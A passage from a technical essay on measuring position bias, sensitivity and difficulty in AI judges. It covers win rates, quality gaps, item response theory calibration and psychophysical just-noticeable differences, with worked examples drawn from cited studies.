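Collecting dozens of votes on every pair of answers is expensive. Pooling the votes by system is cheaper. If system A beats system B on 80% of questions, this method treats A's answers as far better than B's.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between two chatbots by the difference in their win rates in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that made AI judges popular. Six chatbots answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations, and GPT-4 and 58 human experts judged the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Across pairs of chatbots, agreement between GPT-4 and the humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in win rates grew.

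Those figures are correct, but they leave out ties, which removes many of the hard cases. On the first question of each conversation, leaving out ties cut the number of votes from 1,343 to 859. With ties included, GPT-4 and the experts agreed 66% of the time.

High agreement at the top of the range is also weak evidence that GPT-4 can assess an individual answer, because one chatbot nearly always wins there. Two judges who never read the answers, but who each independently pick the stronger chatbot's answer 95% of the time, would agree on 90.5% of questions (0.95² + 0.05²). The 70% agreement is better evidence. If two chatbots win equally often, judges who don't read the answers agree only half the time, so GPT-4 and the experts must have been responding to some of the same things in the answers.

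Like votes, win rates need to be converted to log-odds. On that scale, the step from 85% to 95% is about three times as large as the step from 50% to 60%.

Even after conversion, the distances don't quite add up. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge to compare the answers of 20 models. The judge rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. In log-odds, the gap was a quarter larger than predicted.

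The choice of opponent therefore affects the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models by their win rates against a fixed opponent, and repeated this with each model as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every opponent. The researchers recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results, which gives a single scale that depends less on any one opponent.

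### A gap that depends on the judge's consistency

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2025) is the most thorough early study of how the quality gap affects position bias. It tests 15 AI judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, and shows each judge every pair of answers in both orders. The abstract reports over 150,000 evaluations and the body over 100,000; the main comparisons total 105,600.

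They used three measures:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common answer when it sees exactly the same prompt several times. For the most capable judges it was above 95%, so random variation can't explain most of the changes that followed a swap.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. It runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first answer, to +1, when it always picks the second. Zero means no overall lean.

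On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a consistency of 82%, compared with 57% for Claude 3 Haiku. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell to 23%, and its preference fairness was 0.75, meaning that it mostly picked whichever answer came second.

Newer models still have this problem. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, average consistency ranged from 62% to 70% depending on the criterion, with a lean toward the first answer on every criterion. Judges can also favor the second option. In a *BayesJudge* (2026) test on pairs of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose purely by position 795 times and picked the second summary in 794 of those cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose purely by position only 106 times, with a much weaker lean toward the second summary.

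Shi and colleagues found that judges become more consistent as the quality gap widens. In their regression, the gap explained more of the variation in consistency than any other factor except which model was judging. The result is plausible, but part of it follows from how they define the gap.

One method measures the gap with the judge's own verdicts. The judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent, which is an older chatbot on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench. The system gets one point for a question if the judge prefers its answer in both orders, and half a point if the judge declares a tie or changes its verdict when the order is swapped. The system's average score is its overall win rate, and the quality gap is the distance between that win rate and one half.

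Let w be the share of questions that the system wins in both orders, l the share that it loses in both orders, t the share of consistent ties, and i the share on which the verdict depends on the order. These add up to 1, and position consistency is w + l + t. Then:

overall win rate = w + (t + i)/2

quality gap = |w + (t + i)/2 − 1/2| = |w − l|/2

|w − l|/2 ≤ (w + l + t)/2 = position consistency/2

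The measured gap can't exceed half the position consistency. A gap of 0.4 requires a consistency of at least 80%, whatever the answers are like. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency on DevBench is 23%, so its average measured gap there can't exceed 0.115, even if some systems wrote far better answers than the human did.

This can produce a trend where none exists. Suppose a system's answers are better than its opponent's on 90% of questions in each of two tasks. The judge picks the better answer unless the order of the answers decides its verdict, which happens regardless of their quality. The order decides 20% of verdicts in the first task and 60% in the second. The measured gap is then 0.32 in the first task and 0.16 in the second, and consistency is 80% and 40%. Plotting the two tasks together would make it seem that a wider gap makes the judge more consistent, even though the true gap is the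 same in both.

The formula explains only part of the finding. It rules out a wide gap with low consistency but allows a narrow gap with perfect consistency, since a judge could give each system half the wins and reach the same verdicts in either order. Shi and colleagues also had a reason to keep the order-dependent verdicts. Dropping them would remove the limit, but it would also discard the pairs most likely to be close.

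### What an independent scale adds

The solution is to measure the gap without using the judge. Brocai and Becker did this with 200 school texts that teachers had compared in pairs for ease of reading, and with 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. Six small AI judges compared pairs from each set in both orders. The table shows how consistent three of the judges were on the school texts, for the quarter of pairs that were closest together according to the teachers' judgments and the quarter that were farthest apart.

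| Judge | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% |

Consistency rose with the gap for all six judges on both sets. A judge's inconsistency can't affect the teachers' assessments, so this is much stronger evidence that judges really are more consistent when the options are farther apart. Shi and colleagues' conclusion seems right, even though their own data exaggerate the effect.

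An independent scale can also reveal a failure that Shi and colleagues' measure hides. Gemma-3-4B contradicted itself on more than half of the pairs that teachers found most different. That measure would count those contradictions as ties and shrink the gap to at most 0.23, so the judge's unreliability would be mistaken for similarity between the options.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models chose which of two passages better answered a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages. The models' verdicts changed with the order of the passages more often when the grades were closer. But even when one passage had the top grade for that query and the other was irrelevant, the verdict changed with the order in nearly a third of cases.

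Human scales also have faults. With whole-number essay grades, 28% of Brocai and Becker's pairs have a gap of exactly zero, though some of those essays surely differ in quality. The teachers judged how easy a text would be for students, which is different from testing whether students understood it. The gap in human ratings may also differ from the gap the AI judge detects. Brocai and Becker suspect that some of the models' inconsistency on pairs that people rate far apart arises because the models detect little difference between them.

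### When the weaker system is right

Using people's preferences instead of the judge's would remove the circularity, but the win rates would still measure the gap between systems, while a judge compares individual answers. The weaker system sometimes gives the better answer.

The quality gap is easy to measure in math, because an answer is right or wrong whoever wrote it. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, had eight models solve problems from three math benchmarks and then judge each other's solutions. For each pair of solutions, the judge had to say whether both, neither or only one was correct, and if only one, which. The most useful pairs have exactly one correct solution, because the quality gap is the same in all of them if correctness is all that matters.

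The judges' accuracy was far from constant. It closely followed the difference in overall ability between the model that was right and the model that was wrong, which explained more than 78% of the variation. These are some of the results with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

| Model that was right (overall score) | Model that was wrong (overall score) | Benchmark | Judge's accuracy | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
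| Qwen 2.5 14B (64.5%) | Gemma 2 2B (7.1%) | MATH | 94.6% | 1,655 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (73.9%) | Qwen 2.5 72B (73.9%) | MATH | 49.5% | 206 |
| Gemma 2 2B (7.1%) | Llama 3.1 70B (47.1%) | MATH | 14.5% | 62 |
| Gemma 2 2B (37.5%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (93.5%) | GSM8K | 15.0% | 20 |

In the second row, the same model wrote both solutions, so the gap between systems is zero even though one answer is right and the other is wrong. In the last two rows, a wide gap between the systems made the judge worse because the weaker system had the right answer.

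Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased toward stronger models, and suggest that style is part of the reason. Simple classifiers that saw only word choice or grammatical patterns could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. This is some evidence that style influences judges, but style also correlates with correctness, so even the verdicts of a judge that carefully checked the math would be somewhat predictable from style.

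Problems that a weak model solves and a strong one gets wrong are unusual, which may explain the result without favoritism. The weak model may have been lucky, or the problem may mislead strong models, including the judge. In the third row, Llama 3.1 70B was judging its own wrong answer and may have made the same mistake twice. Comparing judges on the same problems, with the same solutions rewritten in different styles, would help distinguish these possibilities from favoritism.

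Pairing a strong system with a weak one is a poor way to create a wide quality gap. Most pairs will have one, but in some the two answers will be equally good, and in a few the weak system's answer will be better. A judge that favors whichever system seems more capable will still score well overall. In math, checking each answer identifies the exceptions. For essays or advice, someone other than the judge has to rate each answer.

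## How does item calibration put judging tasks on a difficulty scale?

Two answers with very different human ratings can still be hard for an AI judge to tell apart. Item calibration instead measures how hard a task is for the judges. Researchers give the same tasks to many judges, record which tasks each judge gets right, and use the results to estimate task difficulty and judge ability on the same scale. The shared scale lets them pick tasks that are hard enough to reveal a bias in a given judge.

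The mathematics comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. A raw exam score depends on both the student and the exam, so 60% on a hard exam may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Item response theory separates the student's ability from the exam's difficulty.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version is the Rasch model. For a judge with ability θ (theta) and an item with difficulty δ (delta):

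log-odds of a correct answer = θ − δ

A judge with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly on an item of difficulty 1, an 88% chance on an item of difficulty −1, and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 3. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any predictions, so researchers have to choose a zero point, such as the average ability.

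Some items separate strong judges from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a discrimination, a:

log-odds of a correct answer = a(θ − δ)

If one judge's ability is half a unit above an item's difficulty and another's is half a unit below, their chances of judging the item correctly are 73% and 27% when its discrimination is 2. When its discrimination is 0.5, their chances are 56% and 44%, so the item hardly distinguishes them.

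The quality gap corresponds to an item's discrimination in the two-parameter model, rather than its difficulty. The choice curve gives the log-odds as sD, sensitivity times gap, which is the two-parameter model with difficulty set to zero and the judge's sensitivity as its ability. If the gap is zero, every judge picks each option 50% of the time, however sensitive it is. The Rasch model can't represent such a tie, because it implies that a judge of high enough ability will get any item right. Researchers often use it anyway, because it needs only one estimate per item.

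### Who is taking the exam?

A judging task has a judge, a prompt and one or more answers, and researchers have matched these to an exam's students and questions in different ways.

In a test of bias, it is natural to treat the judge as the student and the judging task as the question. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 small open models sort students' science answers into five categories, and counted a grade as correct if it matched the experts' label. They then divided the answers into five groups by estimated difficulty. Because the difficulties were estimated from the same grades, accuracy had to fall from the easiest group to the hardest, but the rate varied widely across models. On one dataset, OpenChat-3.5 still graded 67% of the second-hardest group correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B got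 almost none of it right. As the answers got harder, the models more often mislabeled them "partially correct", whatever the right category was.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles by treating the text under evaluation as the student, its quality as the ability, and each wording of the judge's instructions as a question. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* treats the model that wrote the answer as the student and the prompt it answered as the question. It adds the judge as a rater with its own severity, like a strict or lenient examiner. This extension is called the many-facet Rasch model.

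"Difficulty" therefore means something different in each study. A prompt can be hard to answer well but easy to judge if one model solves it and another writes nonsense. Only the difficulty of judging indicates how easily a cue might change the verdict.

### Reading a bias from two difficulties

To measure a bias by calibration, we can treat a pair of options with the cue and the same pair without it as two items. The bias is the difference between their difficulties. If the pair has a difficulty of 0 without the cue and 1 with it, the cue lowers every judge's log-odds of choosing correctly by 1, even though a very able judge loses little accuracy.

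Educational testers call such a difference in difficulty "differential item functioning". They usually check whether students of equal ability but different backgrounds have different chances of answering the same question correctly. Here the comparison is between two versions of an item instead of two groups of students.

In the two-parameter model, the shift in log-odds is the difference in difficulty multiplied by the discrimination. With a cue, the log-odds in the choice curve are sD − b, which equals D(s − b/D), so the cue raises the difficulty from zero to b/D. Multiplying this increase by the discrimination, D, gives the pull, b. If the cue also changes the discrimination, as the best-seller claim apparently did with the shopping agents, the shift depends on the judge's ability, so no single number describes the bias.

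Choi and colleagues suggest using differential item functioning to study position bias, preferences for long answers and self-preference, but leave it to future work. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) come closer to doing this. They had nine AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate social media comments on a ten-question scale of hatefulness that researchers had already calibrated with 11,143 human annotators. They kept the comment and question estimates from the human ratings fixed, and estimated only how severely each model rated and how it used the rating categories. All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median human.

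When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became clearly less likely to give a more hateful rating. The odds of moving up one category fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B, and the other two models fell in between. The comments and questions were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence of an order effect.

The results for target groups are harder to interpret. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a significant shift in severity, far more than chance would produce. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted. But each group is the target of different comments, and only the human scale makes them comparable. If the annotators were too lenient about hatred of Muslims, an accurate model would show the same shift.

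### Why a 50% success rate is the most informative

An answer tells us a lot about a judge's log-odds if a small change in the log-odds would noticeably change the chance of that answer, and if there is little random noise to hide the change. As with the weak cues earlier, a small change in the log-odds changes a success rate of P by P(1 − P) times that amount. The random variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is also P(1 − P). Statisticians define the information in an answer as the square of that rate of change divided by the variance, which leaves:

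information = P(1 − P)

In the two-parameter model, the information about ability is a² times as large. The standard error of an estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, which gives the number of answers needed to estimate a judge's log-odds with a standard error of 0.5:

| Success rate | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 16 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 22 |
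| 90% | 0.090 | 45 |
| 98.5% | 0.015 | 271 |

An item that a judge has a 50% chance of getting right provides about 17 times as much information about the judge's ability as one it has a 98.5% chance of getting right. GPT-4o's accuracy in Tang and colleagues' wide-gap hiring test was 98.5%. Items that every judge gets right provide no information. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) gave 114 models 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and had to drop 8% of the items because every text-generating model gave the same answer.

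With only two options, a judge that can't tell them apart also scores 50%, by guessing, and an item like that gives no information about ability. Item response models can allow for guessing by adding a floor to the success rate, which Land and Bikel initially set at 50% for pairs. With that floor, an item is most informative about ability at a success rate of about 81%, where it is about six times as informative as at 98.5%. A cue's effect is still best measured at 50%, because a cue can easily change the choice of a judge that would otherwise be guessing.

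### Tests that adapt to the model

The most informative items depend on the ability of the model being tested, so a test can select items as it runs. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for medical questions. The test starts with a random question, estimates the model's ability from the answer, gives the unused question that is most informative at that ability, and repeats until it has given a preset number of questions. Other tests, including one in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), stop once the standard error is small enough.

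The questions that best measure a model's ability can change as it improves. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that the most informative questions in a commonsense benchmark were very easy at the start of a model's training and very difficult by the end. A fixed test chosen for older judges may therefore be nearly useless for more capable ones.

If a capable model gets a few early questions wrong by chance, an adaptive test may keep giving it easy questions, and correct answers to those barely raise its estimated ability. *AgentCAT* (2026) calls this a low-difficulty trap. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) picks at random from the five most informative questions, which keeps the test from relying too heavily on one type. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the selected questions are informative rather than representative, so the share a model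 gets right may not resemble its score on the whole benchmark.

These tests all measure how capable a model is. An adaptive test of bias could use the same methods to find pairs that a judge gets right about 50% of the time without the cue, and then add the cue to those pairs. The comparison would need new answers without the cue, because some pairs will have looked close to 50% only by chance, and accuracy on them will move away from 50% on a second run even if the cue has no effect.

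### Reliable judges or varied texts?

Many judges give scores instead of choosing between options. The graded response model extends the two-parameter model to scores by giving each score a threshold. If a text has quality q and the threshold for score k is t(k), then:

P(score of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − t(k))))

Suppose the discrimination is 2 and the thresholds for scores of 4 and 5 are 0 and 1. A text with a quality of 0.5 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4 and a 27% chance of scoring 5. A cue that inflates scores acts like lower thresholds. If it lowers them all by 0.5, the chance of scoring 5 rises to 50%.

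Choi and colleagues used this model to examine seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images. They gave each judge its original instructions and three versions with trivial changes (typos, extra line breaks or synonyms), then calculated two statistics.

One check measures how sensitive a judge is to the wording of its instructions. For each version of the instructions, Choi and colleagues measured how much the estimated quality varied among texts with the same score, and then how much this figure changed between versions. They consider variation of up to 10% between versions acceptable. When judging the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o passed with 6%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had 60%. On images, the figures ranged from 16% to 132%, so no judge passed. With only four versions, though, one poorly chosen synonym can change the result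 a lot.

The other statistic, marginal reliability, is the variance of the quality estimates divided by the sum of that variance and their average uncertainty. Choi and colleagues want it to be at least 0.7 and write that a low value means a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

The statistic also depends on how much the texts differ, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If the average uncertainty is 0.3 and the quality estimates have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.77. On a more uniform set of texts with a variance of 0.4, the same uncertainty gives a reliability of 0.57, and the judge fails. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when asked whether dialogue replies were understandable. They may all have been bad at this, but even an excellent judge would get a low value if nearly all the replies were understandable.

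*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes this objection to Choi and colleagues and uses KR-20, an older reliability statistic, to demonstrate the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. If 0.52 were the judge's reliability, a perfect judge would be almost equally unreliable.

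The near-equality was partly luck, because the way Claude's errors clustered raised the statistic. Zhu's simulations are more convincing. With the judge's error rate fixed at Claude's 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set of answers got about the same value as a judge with a 10% error rate on a less varied set.

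This is the same problem as a wide quality gap. Texts that differ greatly in quality make a judge look reliable, just as easy pairs make it look unbiased. Zhu recommends reporting any such statistic next to the value that error-free verdicts would produce on the same texts. Correct verdicts also make it possible to measure the judge's errors directly. Claude credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the points they contained.

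### Hard for people, hard for models

Researchers who want to avoid running many judges might calibrate difficulty with human ratings instead. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether difficulty for people matches difficulty for AI judges. In the study, 17 small open models rated 1,600 news summaries that eight people had already rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

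The paper fits separate many-facet Rasch models to the human and AI ratings. Each model predicts a rating from the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater and the strictness of the criterion. Residual hardness is the paper's term for the average distance between the actual and predicted ratings. It's high when raters keep departing from the predicted rating, for whatever reason.

People and AI judges agreed moderately on quality, with a correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all on which judgments were hard, with a correlation of 0.15. Restricting the comparison to three human experts and the seven larger judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for hardness was still only 0.09.

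Some of that weak correlation is probably noise, since an average over three or eight people is a rough measure of difficulty. The differences between criteria are better evidence, because each criterion was tested on 1,600 summaries. Counting anything above the group's median difficulty as hard, factual consistency was hard for the AI judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for the AI judges in 35% and for people in 57%. A test that uses human difficulty to find close calls may therefore miss many tasks on which an AI judge is unsure, especially if they involve checking facts. However, the largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, and stronger judges may find different things hard.

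### Too few models to calibrate with

Educational testers can calibrate a question on thousands of students, but there are far fewer distinct AI models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found in simulations that the error in an item's estimated difficulty shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in that model's answers but doesn't increase the number of models.

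The shortage shows in the student-answer study by Cong and colleagues. When they split the answers into two random halves, the estimates of the graders' abilities correlated above 0.99 between the halves. When they split the 17 graders instead, the estimates of the answers' difficulties correlated at about 0.79.

This seriously limits bias measurement. Even if every judge has a 50% chance of getting an item right, 17 judges give its difficulty a standard error of about 0.49. The difference between two versions of the item then has a standard error of about 0.69, nearly as large as the 0.71 shift that the CEO's recommendation caused in GPT-4o. With 114 judges, the standard error of the difference is still about 0.26. Calibration therefore can't reliably measure how much a cue affects a single pair, but it can measure the average effect over many pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error for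 17 judges falls to about 0.07. Someone interested in only one judge can also ask it repeatedly, if its answers vary.

Takayama and Shimizu suggest using the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, instead of only whether its answer was right. In their simulations, adding 50 models with known probabilities to a sample of 100 improved the difficulty estimates slightly more than adding 100 models with right-or-wrong records. That advantage depends on both kinds of record having the same average, but in real data on 22 models, the probability of the correct option was systematically lower than accuracy. Models that reason before answering often don't provide a usable probability.

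### When every judge shares the bias

If most judges get an item wrong, the answer key may be wrong. Land and Bikel used calibration to find such errors. For each item, they compared two curves, one in which stronger models are more likely to agree with the key and one in which they are less likely to. If the second fits better, the item is suspect. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 most suspicious items, taking into account the opinions of several strong models, and classified 95% as mislabeled.

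Some of the errors are obvious, such as an item whose supposedly better answer says that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Other cases are less clear. One benchmark pairs short, correct answers with detailed answers that contain a flaw, and strong models often prefer the detailed ones. Land and Bikel count many such items as labeling problems, arguing that excessive brevity can be worse than the flaw. But if strong models are just biased toward detail, the method would flag a correct key as wrong, and GPT-5.4 might agree with the flag because it has the same bias.

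Calibration can't distinguish a hard item from one on which all the judges share a bias. Suppose the better answer in a pair is the shorter one, and every judge has a bias of 1.5 toward longer answers. The calibrated difficulty will be 1.5 higher than it would be without the bias. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) similarly describes discrimination as relative to the ranking learned from the judges, not as a measure of correctness.

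Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that we can't learn how much judges favor elaborate wording just by collecting more verdicts. Suppose that judges respond to an answer's quality plus a bonus if it is elaborately worded. If we raise the bonus by 1 and lower the quality of every elaborate answer by 1, all the predicted verdicts stay the same, so we can't work out the size of the bonus from verdicts alone. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the evidence about its size was zero to four decimal places, even though the largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

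The same problem affects estimates of favoritism. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* estimates GPT-4's preference for models from its own company at 0.41 in log-odds, using data that GPT-4 judged. An OpenAI model has the same maker in every comparison, so verdicts from GPT-4 alone can't separate favoritism from higher quality. The paper gives no confidence interval for the estimate.

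Xu and colleagues solve the problem by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and requiring both to have the same quality. This is the same idea as calibrating a pair with and without a cue. A bias that all the judges share, which would otherwise be hidden, appears as a change in difficulty between the two versions. With this design, the evidence about the bonus grew from 10.8 nats with 8 pieces of content to 172.7 nats with 40. (One nat of evidence favors one value over another by a factor of about 2.7.)

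The solution works only for features that the experimenter varies, and only if varying them doesn't change quality. In a set of news summaries, people rated longer summaries higher. When Xu and colleagues corrected the judge's verdicts for length, the share of the best summaries that the judge identified fell from 52% to 43%.

Bias can also distort the estimate of a judge's sensitivity. *OSCAR* considers a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of the first position, but the averaged choice curve is flatter than the judge's real one. For close pairs, the judge's apparent sensitivity is about 36% of the true value. Adding a position term to the model corrects this. On one benchmark, the correction moved GPT-4 from behind Claude v1 to first place, which matched the human votes.

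Anchoring the scale to people, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, also keeps a bias shared by all the AI judges out of the difficulty estimates. When they calibrated the hatefulness scale on the nine models alone, the models ranked the comments much as people had, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide became much harder to endorse relative to the others. With that calibration, the models' strictness on those questions would have counted as a property of the questions. However, any bias the human annotators share becomes part of an anchored scale.

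## How is the smallest quality difference a model can detect found?

Calibrating items takes many judges, but the just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest quality gap that one particular judge can detect. Researchers find it with either of two procedures from psychophysics. The method of constant stimuli tests a fixed set of gaps and fits a choice curve to the results. An adaptive staircase adjusts the gap in response to the judge's answers until it stays close to the threshold.

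### Constant stimuli

The method has four steps:

1. Choose several gaps, ranging from almost nothing to obvious.
2. Make many pairs of options at each gap.
3. Record how often the judge picks the better option at each gap.
4. Fit a choice curve to those rates and read off its steepness, s.

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used this method on models that can read images. In one task, the model saw two circles, one above the other, and had to say which was larger. The radii differed by zero to about 50%, and in most trials the difference was near zero.

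The researchers also shifted each circle by a few random pixels, because the models always gave identical pictures the same response and repeating a picture would have added no information. With a judge like that, the answers at a given gap vary only because the pairs differ in other ways, so the JND depends on the set of pairs as well as on the judge.

The JND follows from the simple choice curve. It is the gap at which the log-odds without a cue, sD, reach ln 3:

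s × JND = ln 3

JND = ln 3 / s ≈ 1.1 / s

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small Alibaba model, had a sensitivity of about 24 per doubling of the radius. Its JND was therefore 0.045 of a doubling, or a 3.2% difference in radius. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, had a sensitivity of about 10 and a JND of 7.7%. (Both models leaned toward answering "above", so these JNDs are measured from each model's parity point instead of from equal circles.)

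The main risk of this method is choosing gaps in the wrong range. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger. Four models were right at least 99.9% of the time, so the study couldn't estimate their sensitivity from their accuracy.

### Measuring bias in JNDs

A cue with a pull of b moves the parity point to b/s. Dividing that by the JND expresses the bias in JND units:

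(b / s) ÷ (ln 3 / s) = b / ln 3

The sensitivity cancels out, so dividing any pull in log-odds by 1.1 converts it to JNDs, even if nobody knows how to measure the quality gap. In Tang and colleagues' hiring test, the CEO's recommendation had an estimated pull of 0.71 on GPT-4o, or about 0.65 JND. JNDs contain the same information as log-odds but are easier to picture, because a bias of 1 JND cancels an advantage that the judge would otherwise spot 75% of the time.

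The choice of unit can change which judge looks more biased. In the circle task, the lower circle had to be 5.7% wider for Qwen to pick it half the time, and 7.1% wider for Gemma. Gemma was more biased by that measure, but its bias was 0.9 JNDs, compared with 1.8 for Qwen. Gemma was worse at telling the circles apart, so each JND was a larger difference in width. For someone affected by the judge's choices, the percentage matters more, because it measures how much worse an option can be and still be picked half the time.

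Kumaran and colleagues also asked which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. The JNDs and biases below follow from their fitted curves. Here the bias is a tendency to choose the left or right patch, and the values are percentages of the average contrast.

| Model | JND | Shift in the parity point | Bias in JNDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.7% | 6.9% | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.7% | 3.5% | 0.2 |
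| Gemma 4 12B | 6.7% | 15.2% | 2.3 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 1.5 |

The two newer models, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash 3, could detect much smaller differences, but their biases were larger when measured in JNDs. The evidence covers only one task and four models, but it is a reason not to assume that more sensitive judges are less biased.

The same method works with text. When Qwen compared the populations of two cities, its sensitivity was 0.90 per doubling of the population ratio. Its JND was therefore 1.22 doublings, so one city needed about 2.3 times the population of the other for Qwen to detect the difference. Qwen also favored whichever city was listed as option A, with a pull of 0.71, the same as that of the CEO's recommendation on GPT-4o.

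### The adaptive staircase

A staircase needs far fewer comparisons because it spends most of them near the threshold. The usual version, called two-down, one-up, narrows the gap after two correct answers in a row and widens it after any wrong answer. If the judge has a chance p of answering correctly, the chance of two correct answers in a row is p². The staircase settles where narrowing and widening are equally likely:

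p² = 0.5, so p = 0.707

Suppose a researcher has accurate summaries of many news stories and plants between one and six factual errors in a copy of each. The judge sees an accurate summary and its flawed copy in random order and has to pick the better one. Every comparison uses a new story. An invented run might go like this, where a reversal is a point at which the gap stops narrowing and starts widening, or the other way round:

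| Comparisons | Planted errors | Answers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 6, then 5, 4 and 3 | All correct | Narrow to 2 |
| 9–10 | 2 | Correct, wrong | Widen to 3 (reversal at 2) |
| 11–12 | 3 | Both correct | Narrow to 2 (reversal at 3) |
| 13–14 | 2 | Both correct | Narrow to 1 |
| 15 | 1 | Wrong | Widen to 2 (reversal at 1) |
| 16–17 | 2 | Both correct | Narrow to 1 (reversal at 2) |
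| 18–19 | 1 | Correct, wrong | Widen to 2 (reversal at 1) |
| 20 | 2 | Wrong | Widen to 3 |
| 21–22 | 3 | Both correct | Narrow to 2 (reversal at 3) |
| 23–24 | 2 | Correct, wrong | Stop (reversal at 2) |

The last six reversals were at 3, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 errors. Their average, 2 errors, is the estimated gap for 70.7% correct. The log-odds are 0.88 at 70.7% and 1.10 at 75%, so the 75% JND is 1.25 times as large, or 2.5 errors. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 24 comparisons.

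The stopping rule comes from an experiment in Naderi and Möller (2020), *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*, in which people compared speech recordings with different amounts of background noise. The staircase started with a gap of 15 decibels, moved in steps of one decibel, and ended after seven reversals or 45 trials. The average JND was 9.9 decibels in a quiet room and 11.3 with simulated street noise. It also differed between loudspeakers and headphones, so a JND depends on the test conditions as well as the listener.

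A simpler staircase narrows the gap after every correct answer and settles where 50% of answers are correct. *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026), a virtual-reality study, used this type because constant stimuli would have required many more trials. Guessing between two options also gives 50% correct, so this staircase can't measure a JND. It can find a parity point, for example by raising a price until the two options are chosen equally often.

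Saving trials matters less with AI judges than with people. Researchers can send a model thousands of comparisons at once, but with a staircase they must wait for each answer before choosing the next gap. A staircase also finds only one point on the curve, which is a problem if the judge favors the first option. If that preference adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the first option and the order is random, the measured 75% JND will be about 23% too large. With constant stimuli, researchers can fit a separate curve for each order and measure both the bias and the sensitivity. I expect constant stimuli to be better for most tests of AI judges, unless each comparison is expensive.

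### What image models notice

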